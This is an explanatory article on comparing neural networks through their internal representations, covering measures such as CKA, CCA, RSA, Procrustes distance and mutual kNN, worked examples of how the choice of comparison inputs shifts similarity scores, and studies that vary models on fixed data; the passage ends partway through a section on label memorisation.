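# Comparing neural networks by their internal representations: what similarity on shared inputs shows, and why the inputs should vary too

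## Why look inside two models to see whether they process data alike

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the numbers before it. Researchers usually compare two networks by their outputs, for instance by how often each answers test cases correctly. They can also compare the numbers computed in between, by feeding both networks the same inputs, recording what each computes at a chosen layer, and calculating a score for how alike the two records are. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use this approach too. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, describe it as a way to compare how two systems process information even when their details look different, as those of a brain and a computer program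 do.

Comparing two models' accuracy can miss differences in how they process the same images. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) started with two identical copies of an image network and 11,788 images of 200 bird species. They trained one copy to name the species and the other to provide input to GPT-2, a language model that had to produce captions describing the bird without mentioning its species or the background. They then trained both copies to name species under identical settings. Caption training did not raise accuracy. Kibria and Lafond also computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each patch of an image contributes to a prediction. In these maps, the caption-trained copy relied less on the background and more on the parts that annotators had marked, such as the beak, wing and tail.

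This matters to anyone who plans to run such a classifier in a new habitat, where the same birds will appear against different backgrounds. Accuracy on the original images doesn't reveal the problem. A saliency map shows which parts of an image a prediction comes from. Comparing internal activations tests more broadly whether two networks arrange a whole set of inputs in the same way.

### What equal accuracy and equal outputs leave open

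Accuracy measures only how many answers are right, so two models with similar accuracy can succeed on different images. If two classifiers each get 75 of 100 images right, they may have all 75 in common or as few as 50. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) compares two models with similar accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, which learned from labelled photographs, scored 75%, and a CLIP model, which learned from images paired with captions, scored 72%. The paper reports that, in the 100 categories where CLIP led by most, people handling objects, daytime outdoor scenes and groups of people appeared more often in the images that only CLIP got right.

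Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared a convolutional network called ConvNeXt with a vision transformer. Both were trained on labelled images and scored 85.5% on ImageNet. When shown pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the transformer classified them by shape more often than ConvNeXt did. ConvNeXt's confidence tracked its actual accuracy more closely than the transformer's did. The researchers found larger differences between these two models and a pair of CLIP models, but the CLIP models scored about 18 points lower on ImageNet, so those differences are weaker evidence that equally accurate models can behave differently.

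If two models give the same answer on every test image, mistakes included, the images may simply have been easy. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that high agreement on one set of inputs does not establish agreement in general, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences.

Two networks can also work differently inside even when their outputs agree on every input. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that nearly arbitrary activity in the middle layer of a two-layer linear network can support the same outputs. To illustrate this, they chose weights that made the middle layer's representations of a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, while the network still solved its task as well as any network of its kind could.

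If two models gave identical outputs on every possible input, a user who only reads the outputs could ignore what happens inside. But nobody can run every possible input, and people also use the inside directly when they take a network's middle layers as the starting point for a new task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that, to match on a task, two models need to preserve only the information the task requires, and they can differ in what else they discard. For example, two bird classifiers might agree on every species while only one of them still carries usable information about the habitat. That difference would matter to a team that reused both networks to map habitats.

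In the literature, functional similarity means agreement between models in what they output or can be used for, and representational similarity means agreement in their internal activations. Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two models behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. Models that behave alike may or may not have different activations.

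People who must make decisions based on limited tests have a practical need for this comparison. A company choosing between two models with the same benchmark score wants to know whether the choice matters. An auditor who has studied one model closely wants to know whether the findings apply to its replacement. Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Comparisons*, connect the question to high-impact models, which will be used on more varied and less familiar data than any test set contains.

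### From activations to a representation matrix

A layer consists of units, also called neurons. For a given input, each unit produces one number, its activation. The activations of all units in the layer, listed in a fixed order, form the layer's representation of that input. In image networks the units often form a grid, which researchers flatten into a single list. Researchers stack the lists for *n* inputs as rows to get a representation matrix, written X for one model and Y for the other. Each row corresponds to an input and each column to a unit. For 10,000 images and a layer of 2,048 units, the matrix holds more than 20 million numbers.

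X and Y can't be compared by subtracting one from the other entry by entry, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Swapping units 7 and 12 in a layer of any trained network, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, swaps two columns of the representation matrix but leaves the outputs unchanged. When two networks start from different random weights, there is no reason to expect units in the same position to play the same role. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a very small example, in which two networks learned to reproduce the boundary of an ellipse, each with an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden unit corresponds to a line across the plane, and the lines of units with the same number differed in both position and direction.

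A toy example with invented numbers shows what survives the renumbering:

| Input | Model A: units 1, 2, 3 | Model B: units 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Dog photo | 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Truck photo | 0.1, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 |

Model B is model A with its units in another order, so the matrices differ column by column, but the relations between the rows are identical. In both models the cat lies about 0.42 from the dog and about 1.0 from the truck. Real pairs are messier, since a feature that one network concentrates in a single unit may be spread over dozens of units in another, so that no reordering lines them up. The rows still match, because the researcher gave both networks the same inputs in the same order, and row 1 stands for the same cat photo in both matrices. The two matrices are comparable only because of these shared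 inputs, so the choice of inputs matters a great deal.

### Three choices in every comparison

Comparing two networks this way requires choosing the models and layers, the inputs to feed them, and the similarity measure, which is the formula that turns the two matrices into one number.

Much of the interest in choosing models lies in their training objectives, the targets that training pushes a network to meet. Four objectives matter most in this literature:

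- In supervised classification, people have labelled each training image with a category, and training adjusts the network until its output matches the label.
- Self-supervised learning does without labels and makes a task out of the data itself. SimCLR, a widely studied method, alters each image in two ways, by cropping or recolouring for example, and trains the network to give the two versions similar representations and to keep different images apart. DINOv2, from Meta, also works from altered views of the same image, with one network learning to match another across 142 million images. Other methods train the network to reconstruct missing parts of an image.
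- Image-text training, the method behind CLIP, trains an image network and a text network together, so that an image and its own caption end up close and mismatched pairs end up far apart. The result can sort images into categories without any training on those categories, by finding the category name whose text representation lies nearest.
- Next-word prediction is the basic objective of language models such as GPT-2: given the beginning of a text, predict the word or word fragment that follows.

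Training on category labels rewards a network only for information that separates the categories, whereas matching captions also rewards information about setting, style or number. Networks trained with different objectives should therefore differ inside, though whether they do depends on the layer. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks on the small images of CIFAR-10, some with labels and others with the self-supervised method SimCLR. The middle layers of the two kinds of network were similar, but the last few diverged sharply. Even the similarity in the middle layers depended on which part of the network they measured. A ResNet adds a series of corrections to a running total, and the running totals were similar across the two objectives, but the corrections beyond the earliest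 layers were not.

The similarity measure can change the verdict too. Grigg and his co-authors used CKA, a score from 0 to 1 that compares how two models relate the inputs to one another. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) also compared a SimCLR network with a supervised one on CIFAR-10. By CKA, the two differed more than two networks that shared an objective but had different random starting weights. The researchers then stitched the networks together, joining the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other, and the hybrid still performed in both directions. The two results are compatible because stitching tests whether one network can use what the other has computed, while CKA tests whether the two have arranged the inputs alike.

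The comparison data are the inputs given to both models to compare them, and they can be unrelated to the data on which the models were trained. Inputs are in-distribution for a model if they come from the same source and population as its training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, new photographs of the same categories are in-distribution, and pencil sketches of those categories are out-of-distribution. The label depends on the model as well as the data. Vishniakov's CLIP models were trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and it is hard to say with confidence what lies outside a collection that large. Comparison data can also be in-distribution but narrow, as when every image comes from a single category.

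Of the three choices, this one has had the least attention. Brown and colleagues described past work as largely "model-centric": researchers varied the models and kept the input data fixed. Such a comparison might run dozens of networks with different objectives, sizes and starting weights on one set of test images. Fixing the inputs is a sound way to isolate the effect of the models, but a score from one dataset doesn't by itself justify a general statement that two models "have similar representations". In Brown and colleagues' own experiments, scores changed with the data but the ranking of model pairs mostly held, which is fairly reassuring.

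### What an internal comparison adds, and where it stops

Comparing internal representations has advantages over comparing outputs. It needs no labels, because the score depends only on the activations, so a researcher can use any images or texts that resemble what a model will process in practice. It works at every layer, so it can locate the depth at which two networks begin to differ, as in the CIFAR-10 study. It also works when the outputs have no common format. A SimCLR network does not name categories, so its answers cannot be checked against a classifier's, but both networks represent each image internally as a list of numbers.

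Comparing representations can also reveal differences that a benchmark score misses. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models and found many pairs that both classified ImageNet well but had dissimilar representations. On datasets confined to one kind of object, such as flowers or pets, they found that any two models that both did well also had similar representations. The relationship between accuracy and internal similarity therefore depends on the images. As the elephant-shaped solution shows, a low similarity score alone does not prove that two models will ever behave differently, but it is a reason to look for inputs on which they might.

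Comparing representations is harder in practice than comparing outputs because it requires access to each model's activations, not just the ability to query the model. An outside auditor of a commercial system may not get that access.

A model's representation matrix has one row for each input the researcher supplied, so a similarity score computed from two such matrices describes the models only on those inputs. Suppose two driving models differ in a group of units that respond only to headlights at night. On a thousand daytime photographs, those units stay near zero in both models, so no similarity measure can detect the difference. If the researcher adds a few hundred night scenes, the score may fall, even though neither model has changed. Ciernik and colleagues raise the same worry about subject matter, noting that two vision models might be highly similar on pictures of raccoons and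 dissimilar on pictures of sunflowers.

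## How a similarity score is computed and how the inputs enter it

To score how similar two networks are, a researcher chooses inputs, records both networks' activations on them, centres the activations and applies a similarity measure. For two very simple networks, a short formula gives the exact effect of the inputs on the score. The worked example below uses inputs small enough to check by hand.

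### From inputs to centred matrices

A language model computes a separate list of activations for every token (a word or a piece of one), so recording activations for a text requires deciding which lists to use or how to combine them. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried both the list at the one token that the final classifier reads and the average of the lists for all tokens in the text.

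Centring means subtracting from each column its average over the *n* inputs. If a unit gives 5.0 for every photograph, its column becomes all zeros and no longer affects the score. In the driving example, the headlight units would not affect a daytime comparison whether they stayed at 0 or at 5. The average depends on every input in the set, so the centred value for one photograph depends on the others. If a unit gives 6 for a photograph, the centred value is 1 in a set where the unit averages 5, and 4 in a set where it averages 2.

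Some measures also need the centred matrices to be rescaled to remove differences in overall size. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt divided each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm, ‖X‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the formulas below, X and Y are always centred.

### What a measure ignores

A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to either matrix leaves the score as it was. Five kinds of change come up repeatedly:

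- Reordering the units swaps columns. Every measure in this section ignores it.
- A rotation replaces X by XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Reflections and reorderings count as rotations in this sense. All distances and angles between inputs stay the same.
- Uniform scaling multiplies every entry by the same positive number.
- A shift adds the same list of numbers to every row. Centring removes it.
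- An invertible linear change replaces X by XA, where some other matrix can undo A. It may stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another, so distances and angles change, but no information is lost.

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore invertible linear changes. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer could undo any such change with its own weights, leaving the network's outputs the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, gave two arguments against. The first is a theorem about layers with at least as many units as there are inputs. Suppose X and Y are the activation matrices of two such layers, with one row for each of *n* inputs. If both have rank *n*, so that no row is a weighted sum of the others, then some invertible linear change turns X into Y. A measure that ignores these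 changes must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third matrix. With 1,000 photographs and 2,048 units, for example, the score would not depend on what the networks had learned.

Their second argument is that training is sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar directions of largest variation, and a measure that ignores stretching would miss that similarity. Kornblith and his co-authors concluded that a measure should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling.

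Sometimes a similarity measure should not ignore even rotation. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations in which each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotation mixes these meanings, so two representations that differ by a rotation are not equivalent for someone who wants to interpret the axes.

### RSA and CKA compare tables of similarities

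The two networks share inputs but not units, so one approach is to compute the similarity between every pair of inputs as each network represents them, and then compare the two tables of similarities.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, does this with a correlation. Writing d_X(i, j) for the distance between inputs i and j in the first model:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation of d_X(i, j) with d_Y(i, j), over all pairs i < j

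For 10,000 inputs there are about 50 million pairs. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the distances in the two models rise and fall together. The original version of RSA filled each table with correlations between the activation lists of two inputs, and compared the tables by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. These choices determine which transformations of the activations affect the score. With straight-line distances, rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling a model's activations does not change the score. With correlations between activation lists, rotation can change it, because the correlation subtracts each input's average over the units, and a rotation changes that average.

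Muttenthaler and colleagues describe RSA as a way of converting two incompatible spaces into compatible ones, in which an item's position consists of its distances from a set of reference items. The reference items are the comparison inputs themselves, so replacing half of the inputs also replaces half of the distances that describe each remaining input.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables, but in its linear form each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activations, found by multiplying them unit by unit and adding the results. The table is XXᵀ for the first model and YYᵀ for the second. CKA treats each table as one long vector, multiplies matching entries, adds the results, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as the cosine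 of the angle between the two vectors.

Kornblith and colleagues showed that this sum over pairs of inputs equals a sum over pairs of units, which gives the usual formula:

linear CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly one unit of the second model varies with one unit of the first. The unit form also uses less memory. For 10,000 inputs and two layers of 512 units, XXᵀ has 100 million entries and YᵀX has 262,144.

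Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the score, and neither does shifting it, because centring removes the shift. Other invertible linear changes can change it. A variant replaces the dot product with a similarity that decreases as two inputs move apart. The researcher has to set how fast it decreases. Kornblith's team used a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so this setting also depends on the inputs. They found that the two versions gave similar results in most experiments.

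*System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites work showing that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to RSA on distances first adjusted by a step called whitening. Without whitening, the two can give very different results, as the worked example will show. One reason is that CKA's sum includes each input's dot product with itself, while RSA uses only pairs of different inputs.

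### CCA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance line up the activations

Other measures try to match the activations directly. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first model's units and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together over the inputs as closely as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁:

ρ₁ = the largest possible correlation of Xa with Yb, over all choices of weights a and b

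CCA then repeats the search, requiring each new weighted sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same model. This yields as many correlations as the narrower layer has units, and their average is the score:

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_p) / p, where p is the number of units in the narrower layer

The score runs from 0 to 1. Invertible linear changes and shifts don't change the CCA score, because the weights a and b can compensate for any stretching. Kornblith's theorem therefore applies, and CCA is informative only when there are more inputs than units.

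Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) runs CCA after discarding each matrix's small principal components, which are assumed to be mostly noise. Principal components are directions in the space of activations, sorted by how much the inputs vary along them. SVCCA keeps enough of the largest to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. In general, only rotation, uniform scaling and shift leave the SVCCA score unchanged. Other changes that don't affect CCA leave it unchanged only if the same components are kept, as Kornblith's analysis shows. For example, stretching a small component can make it large enough to be kept, which changes the score. Lu and colleagues omit this condition when they list SVCCA as unaffected by the same changes as CCA. Another variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps all the correlations and gives more weight to those that account for more of the first model's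 activations, so swapping the two models can change its score.

Procrustes distance allows less freedom in the matching. It rotates one matrix onto the other as well as it can, then measures what is left over:

d²(X, Y) = smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖²_F over all rotations Q = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

The last term uses the nuclear norm, written ‖·‖_*, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). Dividing both matrices by their Frobenius norms turns the formula into 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no match. Rotation does not affect the Procrustes distance, and centring and normalising the matrices removes the effects of shift and uniform scaling. The second form of the equation also works for layers of different widths.

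The unsquared Procrustes distance d is a true distance, so the distance between two models is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. CKA and CCA scores lack this property, which is useful for placing many models on one map.

### Mutual kNN compares neighbourhoods

Mutual kNN asks only which inputs lie close together. For each input, the researcher finds its *k* nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. With N_X(i) for the neighbours of input i in the first model:

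mutual kNN(X, Y) = average over all inputs i of (number of inputs in both N_X(i) and N_Y(i)) / k

The mutual kNN score runs from 0 to 1. If two models share five of ten neighbours for every input, the score is 0.5. A common variant, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs on the two lists combined, which gives 5/15, or about 0.33. Scores from papers that use different variants are therefore not comparable. Rotating or uniformly scaling a model's activations doesn't change the mutual kNN score if the angle between activation lists determines which inputs are near. If straight-line distance is used instead, shifting the activations doesn't change the score either.

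Lu and co-authors trace this measure to Huh and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to compare models of different kinds of data. Huh's group also introduced CKNNA, a hybrid of this measure and CKA. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives its formula. CKNNA is CKA with most of the entries in the two tables left out, so that a pair of inputs counts only if one is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in both models. As *k* grows, more pairs count, and once all of them do, CKNNA is the same as ordinary CKA.

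| Measure | Range | What it ignores besides the order of the units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with straight-line distances | −1 to 1 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift |
| CCA | 0 to 1 | any invertible linear change, shift |
| SVCCA | 0 to 1 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift |
| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift |
| Squared Procrustes distance, normalised | 0 (alike) to 2 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift |
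| Mutual kNN with straight-line distances | 0 to 1 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift |

### Model stitching tests compatibility

Model stitching measures similarity with an experiment instead of a formula. The researcher freezes one network's lower layers and another's upper layers, then connects them with a small adapter called a stitching layer. The adapter is usually limited to a linear transformation plus a shift, so that it can translate between the two representations but do little other computation. The score is the combined network's accuracy relative to that of the network that supplied the upper layers.

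Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared two ways to fit the adapter. The usual way is to train it so that the combined network answers correctly. Direct matching ignores the answers and fits the adapter's output as closely as possible to the activations the upper layers would normally receive. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched the layers within each network to one another. A layer should be most similar to itself. With adapters trained for correct answers, this was true for 64% of layers in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers, while with direct matching, scored by how closely the activations matched, it was true for every layer.

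They explain that an adapter trained on answers can feed the upper layers activations that are unlike any they normally receive but still produce the right category. High accuracy after this kind of stitching is therefore evidence that the upper layers can use the information, and weaker evidence that the two representations were already alike. The result also depends on the inputs, because the researcher fits the adapter on one set and measures accuracy on another, and an adapter that works on CIFAR-10 photographs may fail on sketches.

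### The inputs inside the CKA formula

For linear models, we can see exactly where the inputs enter the CKA score. Let model f map an input x to Ax and model g map it to Bx, where A and B are weight matrices. If the rows of a matrix Z are the *n* centred inputs, the two representation matrices are X = ZAᵀ and Y = ZBᵀ.

The covariance matrix of the inputs is Σ = ZᵀZ/n. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. Substituting X and Y into the three parts of the CKA formula gives:

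YᵀX = BZᵀZAᵀ = n BΣAᵀ

XᵀX = AZᵀZAᵀ = n AΣAᵀ

YᵀY = BZᵀZBᵀ = n BΣBᵀ

The numerator of CKA squares the first of these and the denominator multiplies the other two, so n² appears above and below and cancels:

linear CKA = ‖BΣAᵀ‖²_F / (‖AΣAᵀ‖_F ‖BΣBᵀ‖_F)

A and B come from the models, while Σ comes from the comparison data and appears in every term. No neutral dataset would remove it. Setting Σ to the identity matrix eliminates it from the formula, but that amounts to choosing inputs that vary equally in every direction, unlike photographs and sentences.

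Now take inputs with two coordinates. Model f keeps both, so A is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Model g keeps only the first, so B is the single row (1, 0). Suppose that the second coordinate of the inputs doesn't vary with the first, and write v₁ and v₂ for their variances. Then BΣAᵀ is the row (v₁, 0), AΣAᵀ has v₁ and v₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and BΣBᵀ is the single number v₁. The score is

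CKA = v₁² / (√(v₁² + v₂²) × v₁) = v₁ / √(v₁² + v₂²)

The first dataset consists of the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first coordinate has variance 1 and the second is constant, so v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0, and CKA is 1/√1 = 1.00. Model g discards the second coordinate, but this doesn't lower the score because that coordinate is the same for both inputs.

The second dataset is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each coordinate is 1 once, −1 once and 0 twice, so its variance is 2/4 = 0.5. CKA is 0.5/√(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71.

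The third dataset is (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first coordinate's variance falls to 0.02/4 = 0.005, while the second's stays at 0.5, so CKA is 0.005/√(0.000025 + 0.25), or about 0.01.

The score went from its maximum almost to its minimum, though the models never changed. Even when the inputs vary in both coordinates, the score can be near-perfect despite the difference between the models. On (±10, 0) and (0, ±1), the CKA of the same two models is 0.99995. Correlated inputs can also hide the difference. If the second coordinate always equals the first, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), CKA is again 1.00, because g's single number then determines both of f's.

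Other measures respond differently to the same two models on the same three datasets:

| Inputs | Linear CKA | CCA | Squared Procrustes (0 = alike) | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | undefined |
| (±1, 0), (0, ±1) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| (±0.1, 0), (0, ±1) | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.80 | −1.00 |

CCA stays at 1.00 because it averages over the units of the narrower model, g, which has one unit, and f contains the number that unit computes. RSA, here the Spearman correlation of straight-line distances, is undefined on the first dataset because two inputs give only one distance. On the third dataset it is −1.00 because the two models rank the distances in opposite order. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) are the farthest apart in f and coincide in g, while (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) are the closest pair in f and the farthest apart in g.

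Real networks are nonlinear, so the covariance matrix of the inputs alone does not determine their score. The CKA formula has the same form, but the covariances of the activations, computed on the chosen inputs, replace BΣAᵀ, AΣAᵀ and BΣBᵀ. These covariances can depend on much more than the variances of the raw pixels.

### Which differences between inputs each measure counts

Kornblith's team rewrote CKA and CCA in terms of principal components, which shows how they differ. Each principal component of a model has a pattern of high and low values across the inputs. One version of CCA, which averages squared correlations, squares the overlap between each pattern in the first model and each pattern in the second, then adds up the results with equal weight. Linear CKA adds up the same squared overlaps, but first multiplies each by the variances of both components. If one component has a hundred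 times the variance of another in both models, a match between the large pair counts ten thousand times as much as a match between the small pair.

A slightly larger example shows what this does. Inputs now have three uncorrelated coordinates. Model f keeps the first and second, and model g keeps the first and third, so the models share one coordinate and each has one of its own. The two private coordinates vary equally, and the researcher picks inputs on which the shared coordinate varies more or less than they do:

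| Spread (standard deviation) of the shared coordinate | Linear CKA | CCA | SVCCA | Squared Procrustes (0 = alike) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times that of the private ones | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| one tenth | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.98 |

CCA finds one correlation of 1 and one of 0 on every dataset, so its average is always 0.5. CKA and Procrustes depend mostly on whichever coordinate varies most. In SVCCA, a coordinate with ten times the spread of the other has a hundred times the variance, or just over 99% of the total. The cleaning step then deletes the smaller coordinate, which makes the score jump between extremes.

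Ding and her co-authors measured this kind of weighting in a real network. They ran BERT, a language model, on sentences from a standard collection and deleted the principal components of one layer's activations one by one, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they measured the distance between the reduced representation and the original. The threshold for each measure was the distance it gave between two BERT models trained from different random starts. In the last layer, PWCCA exceeded its threshold after about 55% of the components had been deleted, Procrustes after about 85%, and CKA only after 97%. Determining whether this makes CKA too insensitive requires tests with known answers. Which components are small also depends on the inputs, so other sentences could have made some of the deleted components large.

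The weighting determines which inputs can change a score. Suppose someone adds a single night scene to 10,000 daytime driving photographs. If the headlight units respond to it, their response adds a new direction of variation, which CCA weights the same as any other. The CKA score would barely change. Changing it takes enough night scenes, or scenes that activate the headlight units strongly enough, to make headlights one of the main ways the inputs differ. The same weighting makes CKA less sensitive to a few odd or mislabelled inputs, and makes CCA vulnerable to directions with little variation that contain only noise.

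Mutual kNN depends on the inputs in yet another way. Suppose two models each assign a single number to every photograph in a set of 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 trucks. Model f places cats near 0, dogs near 1 and trucks near 10. Model g places cats near 0, trucks near 1 and dogs near 10. Within each group, the photographs lie at most a few hundredths apart, in the same order and with the same spacing in both models. With *k* = 10, each photograph's nearest neighbours all come from its own group and are the same in both models, so mutual kNN is 1.00. Linear CKA, which for single numbers equals the squared correlation, is about 0.11, because the groups are arranged differently in the two models.

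Suppose instead that both models place the groups at the same three positions, but each orders the photographs within each group at random. CKA is close to 1.00 because nearly all the variation lies between the groups. Mutual kNN falls to about 0.10 because a cat photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each model are a random pick from the other 99 cats, and two such picks have about one cat in common.

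If the researcher drops the dogs and trucks and compares the models on cats alone, CKA rises from 0.11 to 1.00 for the first pair of models and falls from nearly 1.00 to about 0.01 for the second. Mutual kNN stays the same for both pairs because removing distant inputs leaves every cat's neighbours in place. Those neighbours would change only if the researcher removed some of the cats or added photographs close enough to displace them. With only 100 cats, however, a mutual kNN score of 0.10 is no better than chance.

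## Studies that change the models and keep the data fixed

Most of the evidence on how similar neural networks are comes from model-centric comparisons, which change the models and keep the data fixed. These studies can show, for example, that networks with wider layers are more similar to each other on the dataset used, but not that pairs of networks would rank in the same order of similarity on other inputs.

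A variation on the earlier linear example shows that changing the dataset can change which of two models is more similar to a third. Model f keeps both coordinates of its inputs, g keeps only the first, and h keeps only the second. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1, linear CKA is 0.97 between f and g and 0.24 between f and h. If the variances are 1 and 4, the scores are 0.24 and 0.97. A researcher who had only the first dataset would conclude that f is much more like g than like h.

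### A dispute about minds, and an answer from distances

Philosophers raised the problem of comparing two networks before engineers did. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a brain's state space, the space of all its possible patterns of activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons, so their state spaces have different axes, and perhaps different numbers of axes. Churchland had given no rule for deciding when a position in one space corresponds to a position in another.

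Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered Fodor and Lepore's point about dimensions in *Content and cluster analysis* (2000). They trained small networks to sort colours, varying how they encoded the colours and how many hidden units each network had. For each network they calculated the distances between the hidden activations for different colours, then correlated these distances across networks. The networks arranged the colours similarly, even though their activation spaces had different axes. This answer applies only to networks that receive the same colours.

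Neuroscientists had a practical version of the same problem. A brain scanner records blood flow in small blocks of tissue and an electrode records single cells, so their measurements can't be paired one by one. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which avoids the problem by comparing tables of the distances between responses to different stimuli. In a related study that year, Kriegeskorte and other co-authors compared responses to 92 pictures in the visual cortex of humans and monkeys, and found that the responses in both species separated animate from inanimate objects. Kornblith and colleagues cite both lines of work as forerunners of their own.

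### Networks that differ only in their random start

The simplest change to a network is to train it again from different random weights. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did this with four networks modelled on the image classifier AlexNet. All four learned from ImageNet photographs and scored between 58.6% and 58.9% on its validation images. The researchers compared the networks on those same validation images, matching each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Some features therefore appeared in every network, and others appeared in only one.

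When Li's team required each unit to have its own partner, some units had much worse matches. The team suggested that networks may use different numbers of units to do the same work. If one network uses six units to detect faces and another uses five, the sixth has to be paired with an almost unrelated unit. Comparing whole groups of units is then more informative.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared entire layers. They defined a unit's representation as its responses to a finite set of training or validation images. A complete description would list the unit's response to every possible input, but they noted that nobody can compute that list, and they wanted to know how networks handle natural images, not random ones. Later studies mostly adopted this definition, which makes the dataset part of what "representation" means.

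Raghu and colleagues compared a plain convolutional network with a residual one on images from CIFAR-10. The lower layers of the two networks were noticeably similar, and the higher layers were less so. They also compared each layer during training with its final state and found that the lower layers converged first. In one layer of 512 units, keeping only the top 25 directions found by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer.

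Kornblith and colleagues disagreed with earlier work, including the SVCCA study, that had suggested little similarity between the middle layers of separately trained networks. They thought the measures were at fault, and they devised a check. If two networks have the same architecture and training data, then each layer of one should be more similar to the same layer of the other than to any other layer. They trained ten such networks on CIFAR-10, each with ten layers, and counted how often each measure picked the right layer:

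| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression (predicting one layer's units from the other's) | 45.4% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% |
| CCA | 1.4% |

Guessing would find the right layer about a tenth of the time, so the three CCA measures performed at or below chance. Every row of the table used the same networks, so whether random starts seemed to matter could depend entirely on which measure a researcher chose. But when Kornblith's team repeated the check on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, every measure did better than chance, including those based on CCA.

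A layer passes this check if it is more similar to its counterpart than to the other layers, so passing doesn't show that networks from different random starts learn the same thing. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the parts of the activations two networks shared were mainly the largest principal components. In the second-to-last layer, the shared part had about ten dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so the agreement there may come largely from both networks sorting images into those categories.

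### Changing the labels, the width and the depth

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, tested whether networks that learn a general rule end up more alike than networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another five with the same set of random labels. No rule connects a random label to what is in the picture, so a network can learn such labels only by memorising the images.

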